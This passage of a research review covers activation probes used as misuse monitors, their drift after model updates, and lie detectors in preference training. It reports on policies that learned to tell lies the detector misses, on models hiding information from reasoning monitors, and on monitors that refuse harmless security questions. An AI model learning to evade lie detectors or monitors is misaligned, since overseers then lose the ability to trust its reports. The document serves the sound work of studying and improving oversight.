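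Suppose a second check examines only the flagged requests and keeps 95% of the correct alerts and 1% of the false ones. About 86 correct alerts and 10 false ones remain, so precision rises to about 90%. Because the second check runs on about 1,090 requests instead of a million, it can use roughly 900 times as much compute per request as a check on all traffic for the same total compute. It cannot recover the 10 harmful requests that the probe missed, and it wrongly dismisses another 4 or 5.

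The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors. A developer may know that the second check flags 1% of ordinary harmless requests, but it may flag a larger share of the harmless requests that the probe has already flagged, such as nurses' questions about overdoses or programmers' questions about malware. The table shows the results for higher rates.

| False alerts that the second check keeps | Correct alerts left | False alerts left | Precision |
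|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86 | 10 | 90% |
| 10% | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| 30% | 86 | 300 | 22% |
| 100% | 86 | 1,000 | 8% |

If the developer lowers the probe's threshold so that it sends more requests to the second check, the system will catch more harmful requests only if the second check recognises them. Two checks trained on the same examples may miss the same requests.

McKenzie and colleagues found that probes and language models make partly different errors, since adding even a weak language model improved on the probe alone. Their system sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. It sometimes matched a language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. But half the conversations in their test sets were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. In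 real traffic, where most conversations are low-stakes, a conversation with a median score is probably an easy case, and a service would need another rule for choosing what to send.

### Long prompts at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind researchers built to detect prompts asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one middle layer, and only for the user's input. The researchers trained most of them on short prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

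| Method | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long harmful prompts missed | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.6% |
| Highest token score for each part of the probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe, best window of 10 tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
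| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

Averaging a probe's scores across a long prompt fails because a short harmful request barely changes the average. Taking the highest score avoids this but gives every harmless token a chance to cause a false alert. Even if that chance were one in a million, independently for each token, about 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would trigger an alert. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages scores within short windows and takes the highest average.

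The weighted error makes the selected probe look better at finding attacks than it is. The researchers gave a false alert on everyday traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The probe missed 26% of harmful conversations that developed over several turns, but these misses add little to the weighted error.

In the tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the selected probe both raised false alerts more often on harmless cybersecurity questions chosen to resemble attacks than on everyday short prompts. Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the security questions and the probe 6.7%, compared with 0.3% and 0.7% of the everyday prompts. If most of the probe's false alerts are security questions, a second check by Flash would wrongly confirm far more of them than its error rate on everyday prompts suggests.

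Kramár and colleagues combined the probe with Gemini Flash. Their system accepts the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends the prompts in between to Flash. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. A setting that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt still had a slightly lower error than Flash alone. The error bars are wide, so the savings are better established than the gain in accuracy. Sending more prompts to Flash beyond the best setting raised the error again, presumably because Flash then reversed some of the probe's correct decisions.

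The researchers write that their findings informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. They do not report error rates from that deployment.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

Cunningham and colleagues built their system to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange, including the answer as the model writes it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that reads the text. For these exchanges, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

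From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without controlling the answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Out of a million exchanges, the classifier would check about 55,000 and the system would have refused 500. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many of those refusals would have been correct. If only 100 exchanges in a million were harmful, at least 400 of the 500 refusals would be mistakes, but together they would affect a very small share of users.

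The newer study compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the result in the earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations. Those two figures come from different traffic and different versions of Claude. In the newer study's comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, and a two-stage system without a probe refused 0.036%. By that measure, adding the probe did not reduce refusals.

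The new system used about an eighth as much computation as the two-stage system without a probe, and about a fortieth as much as a single classifier reading every exchange. Its overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. The original system was reported to add 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. If the previous generation added about the same, the new system adds less than 1%.

People hired to get past the safeguards spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying. They found one serious weakness, but no approach that worked on all eight test questions.

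The study also suggests that the two stages, a probe and a text classifier, miss different attempts at misuse, even when they learn from the same examples. On a set of attempts to obtain forbidden help, the probe's ranking of the exchanges matched the Haiku-based classifier's less closely than two text classifiers' rankings matched each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attempts than combining the two text classifiers. This is weaker evidence about false alerts, because the set contained no ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

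### Activation monitors in use by autumn 2026

OpenAI adopted the same kind of tool in 2026. Its system card for GPT-5.6 says that two of the models, Sol and Terra, run with new activation classifiers for sensitive subjects, which can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, an alert pauses the answer until a separate check either blocks it or lets it continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that OpenAI added activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse.

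OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. This figure does not show how well the activation classifiers work, because it covers all the safeguards together and counts activity that was only potentially harmful. The company acknowledged that harmless users would notice the restrictions, and let them retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

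Anthropic announced probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6. They flag potential misuse as the model generates its response, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*, which also describes an expanded ability to block traffic.

These systems look for harmful requests by users. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* noted that neither the Anthropic study nor the Google study deals with misbehaviour that originates in the model. To detect such misbehaviour, OpenAI uses classifiers that read the model's written reasoning and its actions. When the classifiers pause a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to approve the next action, while a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warns that the system will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

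OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that this monitoring covers all use of the model with tools and takes significant compute. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and calls for auditing methods that examine more than the reasoning. Activation probes are an obvious candidate and would take much less compute, but the lie detectors tested so far make too many errors to screen all traffic without a strong second check.

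### How users and traffic change

An alert doesn't change the model's weights, but users can change what they write. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". After a refusal, a harmless user or someone with bad intentions may find such a rewording by accident.

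How much users can learn from an alert depends on how the developer responds. If the model refuses, users learn that something in the exchange crossed the threshold. They learn nothing if the alert is only logged, and a user who is banned a week later learns little about which message caused the ban. Developers can therefore slow users' adaptation by responding later, but they must then let the flagged answer through.

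Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the monitor. The simple averaging probe in the Google study caught 86% of short harmful prompts but less than 1% of long ones. If a service started accepting longer prompts, the probe's overall catch rate could fall sharply even if its weights, its threshold and the model stayed the same. New customers or a new coding product could similarly change the rate of false alerts.

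A developer who watches only the alerts would probably notice an increase in false ones, but not an increase in misses. Randomly checking unflagged requests helps little when harmful requests are rare. In the base-rate example, the probe misses 10 harmful requests in a million, so a reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged requests would expect to find 0.1 of them. To detect an increase in misses, developers need to regularly test the monitor on known harmful requests that resemble current traffic.

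Examples from current traffic can also improve the probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run raised its accuracy. With more examples, it outperformed the best prompted language model. Retraining the probe does not change the model it monitors. If all the new examples come from earlier alerts, though, they will include none of the cases the probe missed.

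### When flagged conversations become training data

A monitor exerts training pressure once a developer uses its alerts to change the model. This is a natural step, since flagged conversations show where the model gives answers it shouldn't. OpenAI's overview of Astra presents monitoring partly as a way to find opportunities to improve alignment. The developer may write better answers to the flagged requests and fine-tune the next version on those answers. The problems that the monitor misses then go uncorrected, as happened when OpenAI patched cheats.

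Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful answers a month and the monitor catches 900. The developer trains the model to refuse requests like those 900, and the next month it gives only 45 such answers. If the training doesn't carry over to the kinds of request the monitor misses, the model still gives the other 100 harmful answers. Alerts have then fallen by 95%, but harmful answers have fallen by about 86%, from 1,000 to 145. The share of harmful answers the monitor catches has dropped from 90% to 31% (45 of 145), although it scores every text as before.

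The training still helps a lot in this example, and in practice the model would probably also refuse some of the missed requests. But alerts make the improvement look larger than it is, and if the process is repeated, the monitor misses a growing share of the remaining harm. Adding examples from other sources, such as user reports and tests by outside experts, reduces this effect because those sources don't depend on the probe.

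### Revalidation after an update

Fine-tuning also changes the activations, so the monitor may no longer score every text as it did before. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the unchanged probes again. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

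Storing the weights at lower precision to save memory lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1 to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54%. Across all the updates, drops of this size were most common in probes for personal information, at 57% of cases, and least common in probes for unsafe requests, at 8%. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present but in a somewhat different direction.

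Checking the AUC after an update is not enough, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. For example, if the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed and the threshold flags the top 1% of them, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false positive rate from 1% to about 15%.

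Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, observed a change of this size. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept them fixed across 16 public model updates, testing 18 combinations of update and dataset. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten combinations and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058, and none of the 18 probes would have counted as out of date under Duan's criteria. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), which tests probes designed to survive updates, also counts a probe as out of date only when its AUC falls by at least 5 points, so it would miss the same problem.

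In a cascade, the first sign of such a shift is a higher cost. At a million requests a day, the probe would send about 150,000 harmless requests to the second check instead of 10,000. In a system like Anthropic's, where the probe's score counts towards the final decision too, the shift could also cause more refusals.

The threshold is easy to reset. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them, which restored the false positive rate without new labels. They cite another study in which this worked only when the harmless prompts came from the same population as those originally used to validate the threshold. Duan instead learns a mapping from the new model's activations back to the old model's, using unlabelled texts that both models have processed. This recovered enough AUC to meet his standard in all 111 cases that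 needed repair. When Shire and Kim tried such mappings, they preserved AUC but often left the false positive rate far from its target, so a developer who uses a mapping should also reset the threshold.

Neither repair shows how many harmful requests the monitor still catches. Measuring that requires a fairly large number of labelled harmful requests. With 100 examples and a true catch rate of 90%, chance moves the measured rate by about 3 percentage points, so a real fall to 85% could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 examples, it moves by about 1 point.

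Duan's results suggest that developers should check every probe and threshold after any fine-tuning. This is a recurring task because developers update models often. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes new versions of GPT-5.6 models, released with the same set of safeguards as the originals. A developer can keep the same kinds of safeguard and still refit every probe and threshold.

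## Lie detectors in preference labelling

A lie detector can change a model's weights even if its score never enters the reward or the loss, because it can influence which answer labellers choose in a preference pair. Developers might use a detector this way because a plausible lie can fool a labeller, and training on that labeller's choices then teaches the model to lie plausibly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learned to persuade evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. The reward came from a reward model trained on people's choices. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers, correctness rose, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell.

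### From a flag to the weights

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a scheme that sends suspicious answers to someone who checks them properly. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and call the scheme Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector (SOLiD). Scalable oversight means supervising models on more work than experts could check by hand. SOLiD assumes two kinds of labeller. An ordinary labeller is cheap but prefers a lie to the truth if nothing gives the lie away. A careful labeller is expensive but recognises lies and rejects them. The scheme has four steps:

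1. Careful labellers mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and the developer trains a linear probe on them.
2. The probe scores a much larger set of answers. Those above a threshold go to a careful labeller, and the rest go to an ordinary one.
3. The labellers' judgements turn each pair of answers into a chosen one and a rejected one.
4. The policy learns from these pairs. With DPO it does so directly. With GRPO, a reward model first learns to predict the labellers' choices, and the policy then trains to score well with the reward model.

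The probe is used only in the second step. It is a frozen reader because it reads the original model's activations. Cundy and Gleave point out that alerting labellers to possible deception amounts to the same scheme, with one person in both roles.

To test it, they built DolusChat, a set of 65,000 invented conversations written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one, an assistant inside a smartphone app has a log showing that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it and praises the month's growth in users. Every conversation has one truthful and one deceptive answer, and the deceptive answer always contradicts something in the conversation. They trained the probe on 5% of the conversations, kept another 5% for the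 final evaluation, and turned the remaining 58,500 into preference pairs.

### Which lie earns the most

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers with fixed rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Lie that the detector flags | −1 |

If the truthful answer has reward R_t and the lie R_d, the simulated labellers choose the truthful one with probability

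e^(R_t) / (e^(R_t) + e^(R_d))

They therefore prefer a lie to the truth 73% of the time when the detector misses the lie, and 12% of the time when the detector flags it. (The 2025 paper gives 5% for flagged lies, but the rewards it uses imply 12%.) The best strategy under these rewards is to tell lies that the detector misses, and Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their scheme doesn't remove this incentive.

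Whether the policy can exploit the incentive depends on what it learns about the detector. If it told the kinds of lie found in DolusChat without having learned which ones the detector misses, its average reward would be 2 − 3t, where t is the detector's true positive rate. That exceeds the reward for truth only when t is below one third, so even a mediocre detector would make honesty more rewarding than lying. But if the policy learns which lies the detector misses, lying earns more reward whenever the detector misses more than two thirds of the policy's own lies, no matter how many of the dataset's lies it catches.

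### How accurate the detector has to be

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, which gave deceptive answers to 22% of the test questions before any of this training. Cundy and Gleave changed the detector's threshold to get different true positive rates. With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the policy ended up lying in more than 85% of its answers, and with a sufficiently sensitive detector it became mostly honest. The paper examines three of the trained policies in detail:

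| Training method | Lies the detector catches | Policy's answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The second policy had learned which lies the detector misses. Against a detector that catches 57% of lies, indiscriminate lying would earn an average reward of 0.29, compared with 1 for telling the truth. But almost all of this policy's answers scored below the detector's threshold. In one test conversation, a museum's records state that an exhibit about a company's environmental achievements is fabricated, and a visitor asks whether anyone has verified the claims. The lie in DolusChat is that someone has, and the detector gives it a probability of deception above 0.9999. A GRPO-trained policy replied that the exhibit used public reports and needed no independent verification, and the detector gave this reply a score of 0.0006.

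A sensitive detector works partly because it leaves few missed lies in the training data. A detector that catches 70% of lies misses about 17,550 in 58,500 pairs, and the simulated labellers prefer about 12,800 of those to the truth. A detector that catches 99% misses 585, and the labellers prefer about 430 of them. They also prefer about 6,900 flagged lies by chance, so the reward model has to learn what the missed lies have in common from a few hundred examples among thousands of misleading ones.

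A better reward model should need fewer examples, and a further experiment supported this. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy choices. The detector then had to catch about 75% of lies before the policy turned honest, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. They doubt that the reward model explains the whole effect. When the detector's true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that this reward model recognised rose only from 35% to 55%, while the policy's rate of lying jumped from about 25% to about 90%. A jump isn't very surprising, though, because reinforcement learning keeps pushing the policy towards whichever answer scores higher, even if the difference is small.

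Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90%, but cost gives developers a reason to accept a lower one. Their probe caught about 91% of lies when allowed to flag 1% of truthful answers, and about 68% when allowed to flag only 0.1%. A developer who lowered the false positive rate to save money on careful labelling could therefore end up training a deceptive policy instead of an honest one.

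The deceptive policy only partly evaded the lie detector. Many of its answers scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers. A developer could have noticed this by looking at the whole distribution of scores, or could have caught more of these answers by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

### Learning from samples and from fixed pairs

DPO policies stayed below 25% deception at realistic true positive rates, and their deception rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. Both methods used the same pairs, so the difference comes from how they train the policy.

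During GRPO training, the policy generates new lies and the reward model scores them. In these experiments, GRPO sampled eight answers to each prompt. Suppose six are truthful, one is a lie the detector would flag and one is a lie it would miss, and the reward model scores them all correctly. The advantages are about +0.16 for each truthful answer, −2.40 for the flagged lie and +1.44 for the missed one, so the missed lie gets nine times as much reinforcement as a truthful answer. The policy then generates similar lies more often, and later groups contain variations on them, which the reward model also scores.

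With DPO, the policy learns from pairs of answers that another model wrote in advance. The answers in a pair differ in many ways. Because the policy never gets scores for variations it writes itself, it can't learn which difference made the detector miss a winning lie. It mainly learns how often lies win. Cundy and Gleave note that, compared with GRPO, DPO keeps the policy's rate of lying much closer to the rate at which the labellers preferred lies.

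DPO's low rates are less impressive because the original model's rate was already 22%. DPO may have barely changed the honesty of a policy that ends at 20%. Cundy and Gleave also point out that DPO usually performs worse than methods that train on the policy's own samples, so a developer who chooses it for safety may lose some of the improvement the training was meant to bring.

### What the KL penalty does

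The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, GRPO policies trained with a weak penalty gave undetected lies in about 90% of their answers, and the rate fell as the penalty grew. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less, apparently because the reward model hadn't learned to favour lies the detector missed. The penalty made no significant difference with DPO.

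The penalty helps because the reference model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on the labellers' chosen answers, was mostly honest. Lies that reliably get past the detector may be very different from anything that model would write. With an extremely weak penalty, the policy's answers all followed one template that opened with "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest". An inspector would spot the template immediately. At the default strength, the answers were varied and fluent.

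DolusChat only distinguishes truthful answers from deceptive ones and doesn't measure how useful an answer is, so the experiments can't measure how much improvement in usefulness a strong penalty prevents. Cundy and Gleave doubt that developers of frontier models could use such a strong penalty, because training for reasoning models uses increasingly weak penalties.

### Larger models

It was unclear whether the scheme would work better or worse on larger models. Their activations separate lies from truth more cleanly, which helps the detector, but a larger reward model may learn the labellers' weaknesses from fewer examples. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Cundy and Gleave co-wrote, extended the range to 405 billion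 parameters with Llama models and also tested Qwen models of up to 32 billion.

The follow-up used a variant of GRPO. A fixed KL penalty lets models of different sizes move different distances from their reference models, so the researchers adjusted the penalty during training to keep that distance at about 0.15 nats. They measured undetected deception, the share of all answers that were deceptive and that the detector didn't flag. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% for the 1-billion-parameter Llama to 14% for the 405-billion-parameter one.

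The trend is fairly solid where the detector caught at least 80% of lies, because the trend remains significant when the largest model is excluded. At lower detection rates, it depends on a single training run of that model. For Qwen, the trend was significant at detection rates of 90% and 99% but not at 70% or below.

Larger models were also more honest before training. The smallest gave deceptive answers to around 80% of the questions, and the largest to less than 20%. Some of the small models' deceptive answers were probably due to confusion, because these models tended to make up content that was missing from the conversation. The reference model's rate of undetected deception predicted the final policy's rate about as well as the reward model's preference for missed lies did, so better detection does not fully explain the fall from 34% to 14%. The larger policies provide stronger evidence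 for the scheme, because they ended with less undetected deception than their own reference models when the detectors caught at least 90% of lies.

Larger reward models were better at favouring lies that the detector missed, at least when the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer. In these experiments, the greater honesty of the larger reference models outweighed this effect. That might not continue, particularly if a developer starts from a capable but less honest model.

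Hollinsworth and colleagues also found a problem with how the earlier study counted lies. Both studies used GPT-4o to judge whether answers were deceptive. The older prompt asked it to choose between truthful and deceptive, while the newer one tells it to count omissions and other misleading statements. On a policy trained with a 70% detector, GPT-4o found lies in 57.5% of answers with the old prompt and 74% with the new one. A person who reviewed the 33 disagreements without seeing either verdict agreed with the new prompt's verdict on 28. The two prompts' results differed much less for the original model. Training had evidently favoured the kind of lie that the old prompt tended to miss, such as playing down a problem or changing the subject. The 2025 study's rates are therefore probably too low, but the overall pattern is the same under both prompts.

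### Leaving out the careful labeller

The scheme's main drawback is that careful labellers have to check every flagged answer. If there are 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, and the detector catches 80% of the lies and flags 1% of the truthful answers, the labellers have to check 48,600 answers. In this case, checking the same number at random would also be enough to make honesty better rewarded than lying.

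The detector saves more labelling when lies are rare. Cundy and Gleave consider 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies, and a cheaper detector that catches 80% of the lies and flags 5% of the truthful answers. Training the detector and checking the answers it flags takes 18,000 careful labels. By their formula, a lie then receives an average reward of −0.4. If the developer instead checked 18,000 answers chosen at random, a lie would receive about 1.55 on average, more than a truthful answer.

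A variant called SOLiD-Defer removes the careful labellers once they have provided the detector's training examples. It gives every flagged answer a reward of −1, even if the answer is truthful. In Cundy and Gleave's first tests, it worked about as well as the full scheme until the detector's true positive rate exceeded 90%, when deception appeared to rise again. They suggested that false positives give the reward model more information about what the detector reacts to. If a detector caught every lie but also flagged many truthful answers, the best strategy would be to tell the truth in words that don't trigger it.

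Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't see this rise. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, both versions ended at roughly 10 to 20% undetected deception. SOLiD-Defer did about as well as the full scheme even when the detector wrongly flagged about half of all truthful answers. The reward values may partly explain this. When both answers in a pair are flagged, each is equally likely to be chosen, but when only the lie is flagged, the truthful answer is chosen 88% of the time. If half the pairs are of each kind, the truthful answer is still chosen about 69% of the time, so the labels are much noisier but still favour honesty.

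However, the half of truthful answers that the detector flags is unlikely to be random. If it tends to flag bad news or apologies, for example, SOLiD-Defer would teach the policy to avoid them even when they are truthful. DolusChat has no measure of quality that would show this. In SOLiD-Defer, the detector's output also determines the reward without any human check, which is close to using a probe directly as the reward.

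### When the detector's training data do not match

In the main experiments, the detector's training examples and the preference pairs came from the same dataset. Developers often won't have labelled lies for their task and will need to use a detector trained on other data. To test this, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, and on 612 simple statements such as "The largest flower in the world is the daisy," then applied them to DolusChat.

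The trained policies were about as honest as before, especially with sensitive detectors, but the detectors flagged truthful answers far more often. The table uses Hollinsworth and colleagues' false positive rates for detectors that catch 90% of lies. The last column applies these rates to 100,000 answers containing 5,000 lies, of which each detector would catch 4,500.

| Models | Detector trained on | Truthful answers flagged | Truthful answers sent for careful review |
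|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | DolusChat | 0.3% | 285 |
| Llama | MASK | 3.7% | 3,515 |
| Llama | Simple statements | 14% | 13,300 |
| Qwen | DolusChat | 1.9% | 1,805 |
| Qwen | MASK | 43–67% | 40,850–63,650 |

At Qwen's rates, careful labellers would have to review around half of all the answers, and the detector would save little.

A detector can fail in the same way when a different model wrote the answers. The lies in DolusChat are short and come from other companies' models. The researchers also had each Llama model write its own truthful and deceptive answers to the DolusChat questions, which produced a usable pair for about 90% of them. Detectors trained on the original answers worked poorly on these new ones. On the 8-billion-parameter model, a detector set to catch most lies also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Training on both sets of answers reduced the false positives.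 On the 70-billion-parameter model, this kept the false positive rate about as low as in the original set-up for detectors that caught up to 90% of lies.

Missed lies are what make a policy deceptive, and unlike false positives, they don't show up in the cost of labelling. The comparisons above depend on knowing what share of lies each detector catches in the new data, and measuring that requires labelled lies from those data. A developer without them could set the threshold to catch 90% of lies, actually catch 60%, and have no sign of the problem except a small number of flags.

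### Lies that nobody asked for

Most of the deceptive answers that the Llama models wrote themselves were responses to prompts telling them to deceive. The models wrote a small share without being told to deceive, and these are the closest examples in either study to the lies a developer would worry about. At the threshold used for labelling, the detectors flagged only 9% of these uninstructed lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter one. They scored an uninstructed lie higher than a truthful answer to the same question 53% to 72% of the time, compared with 90% to 100% for instructed lies.

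Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the unprompted lies were subtle. In one example, an assistant reports on the security of a diplomatic convoy. The answer labelled deceptive first says there were no reported incidents, but then describes the breach almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. Some of these labels may be wrong, since the judge in the study's human check disagreed with a person on 7 of 50 answers.

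Even so, this is the biggest weakness in the evidence for the scheme. If a detector flags only 9% of the lies in a preference dataset, the simulated labellers prefer the lie in about 68% of pairs. If it flags only 2%, they prefer the lie in about 72%. Training on those choices would encourage lying almost as much as training without a detector. The encouraging results, at detection rates of 90% and 99%, apply to lies that resemble the detector's training examples.

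A frontier model might also lie about things that its developer can't look up, such as its own aims or whether it failed a test on purpose. Every lie in DolusChat contradicts the conversation, so a model that reads the text can catch it. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the setting "somewhat contrived" for this reason and expect text-reading monitors to do better there than probes. A probe would be most useful when the text doesn't reveal the truth, and neither study tests SOLiD on such cases. Cooney and colleagues' detectors did much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell, which suggests that a true positive rate of 90% would be hard to reach in that situation. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog adds that a lie detector scores only assertions, while a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

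In other ways the experiments may be harsher than real labelling. The simulated labellers prefer every undetected lie to the truth on average, but real labellers would recognise some lies and dislike others. Every pair in DolusChat also contains one lie and one truthful answer, whereas in practice many pairs would contain two honest answers of different quality. Those honest pairs would dilute the incentive to lie, but they would also leave fewer examples to teach the policy that honesty is rewarded.

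A developer with a limited supply of trusted labels could also train on them directly. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested methods on models that lie in different ways, and fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception was among the best. Cundy and Gleave keep the ordinary labellers on the grounds that these labellers can tell better honest answers from worse ones. This is plausible, but testing it would require a dataset that measures both the quality and the honesty of answers.

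## Probe scores as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a probe's score can serve directly as the reward, without a labeller. The main attraction is that a probe can score a text with very little extra computation. Checking whether a model invented a date otherwise takes a web search, and training may need millions of such checks. The risk is that the policy learns to score well on the probe without getting its facts right.

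The most developed example is reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), which Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire published in February 2026. They used it to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters.

### Four probes

Gemma first answered the prompts that Obeso and colleagues had written to elicit names, dates and citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then picked out about 5 million checkable claims, roughly 65 per answer, and checked each twice on the web. It found support for 65% of them and none for 23%. The rest were undecided, including those where the two checks disagreed.

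Gemma's second task was to keep, retract or correct each unsupported claim. The prompt presented the answer as a student's and the claim as one a grader had flagged. Gemma did poorly, keeping 39% of the false claims and succeeding in only 15% of its attempted corrections. Its retractions were better, with 69% withdrawing the right detail. Gemini graded these attempts too.

With these labels, Prasad and colleagues trained four probes on the original Gemma's activations:

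1. A localisation probe marks the tokens that make up a claim.
2. A classification probe estimates how likely the claim is to be false. Its AUC on validation data was 0.94.
3. A correction probe estimates how likely a correction is to fix the error without adding a new one.
4. A retraction probe estimates how likely a retraction is to withdraw the right detail.

The first two are the monitoring probes, and the last two supply the reward.

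### From a flagged claim to a reward

At each training step, the policy writes long answers. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes them, and the monitoring probes flag every claim whose estimated probability of being false is at least 0.7. For each of about 1,000 flagged claims, the policy writes 32 follow-ups in a separate context, each of which keeps, retracts or corrects the claim. The frozen copy processes the follow-ups, and the correction or retraction probe scores them. As in GRPO, the update makes follow-ups that score above the average of their group of 32 more likely.

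The reward depends on both the probe's estimate and the frozen Gemma's judgment of each follow-up's text. An illegible follow-up gets −0.2, and one that is vague or that Gemma judges to keep the claim gets 0. A correction that passes gets the probe's estimate, up to 0.95, while a retraction gets 0.65 times the estimate because retracting is easier. A further adjustment steers the policy towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions. Without it, a correction that the probe scores at 0.8 would earn 0.8, and a retraction scored at 0.9 would earn about 0.59.

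### What the frozen reader prevents

Because the reader is frozen, the policy can raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by directly shifting the activations that the probe reads. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) notes the same advantage in training a model to write practice tasks for other models.

The text judge and a KL penalty limit the policy's drift towards text that probes on the frozen copy score too highly. But the judge is the same frozen Gemma, so it may miss the same errors as the probes. A frozen copy is also better suited to detecting invented dates than lies, because it lacks whatever the policy has learned since the copy was made.

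A frozen probe also doesn't guarantee a useful reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* reports that an accurate, well-calibrated probe can still fail if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, because training then has no differences to learn from. It recommends measuring how much the reward varies across the original model's samples before training.

### Where the 58% comes from

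Prasad and colleagues report that hallucinations fall by 58% with their full system, which combines the trained policy, the monitoring probes and best-of-32 selection of follow-ups. The table breaks this reduction down using averages calculated from their results on 999 test prompts.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Part of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
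| Trained policy with follow-ups inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After counting the claims that follow-ups resolve | 7.4 | 13 points |

A user who downloaded only the trained policy would get just the first 10 points. Even these are a side effect, because training rewarded the follow-ups, not the original answers.

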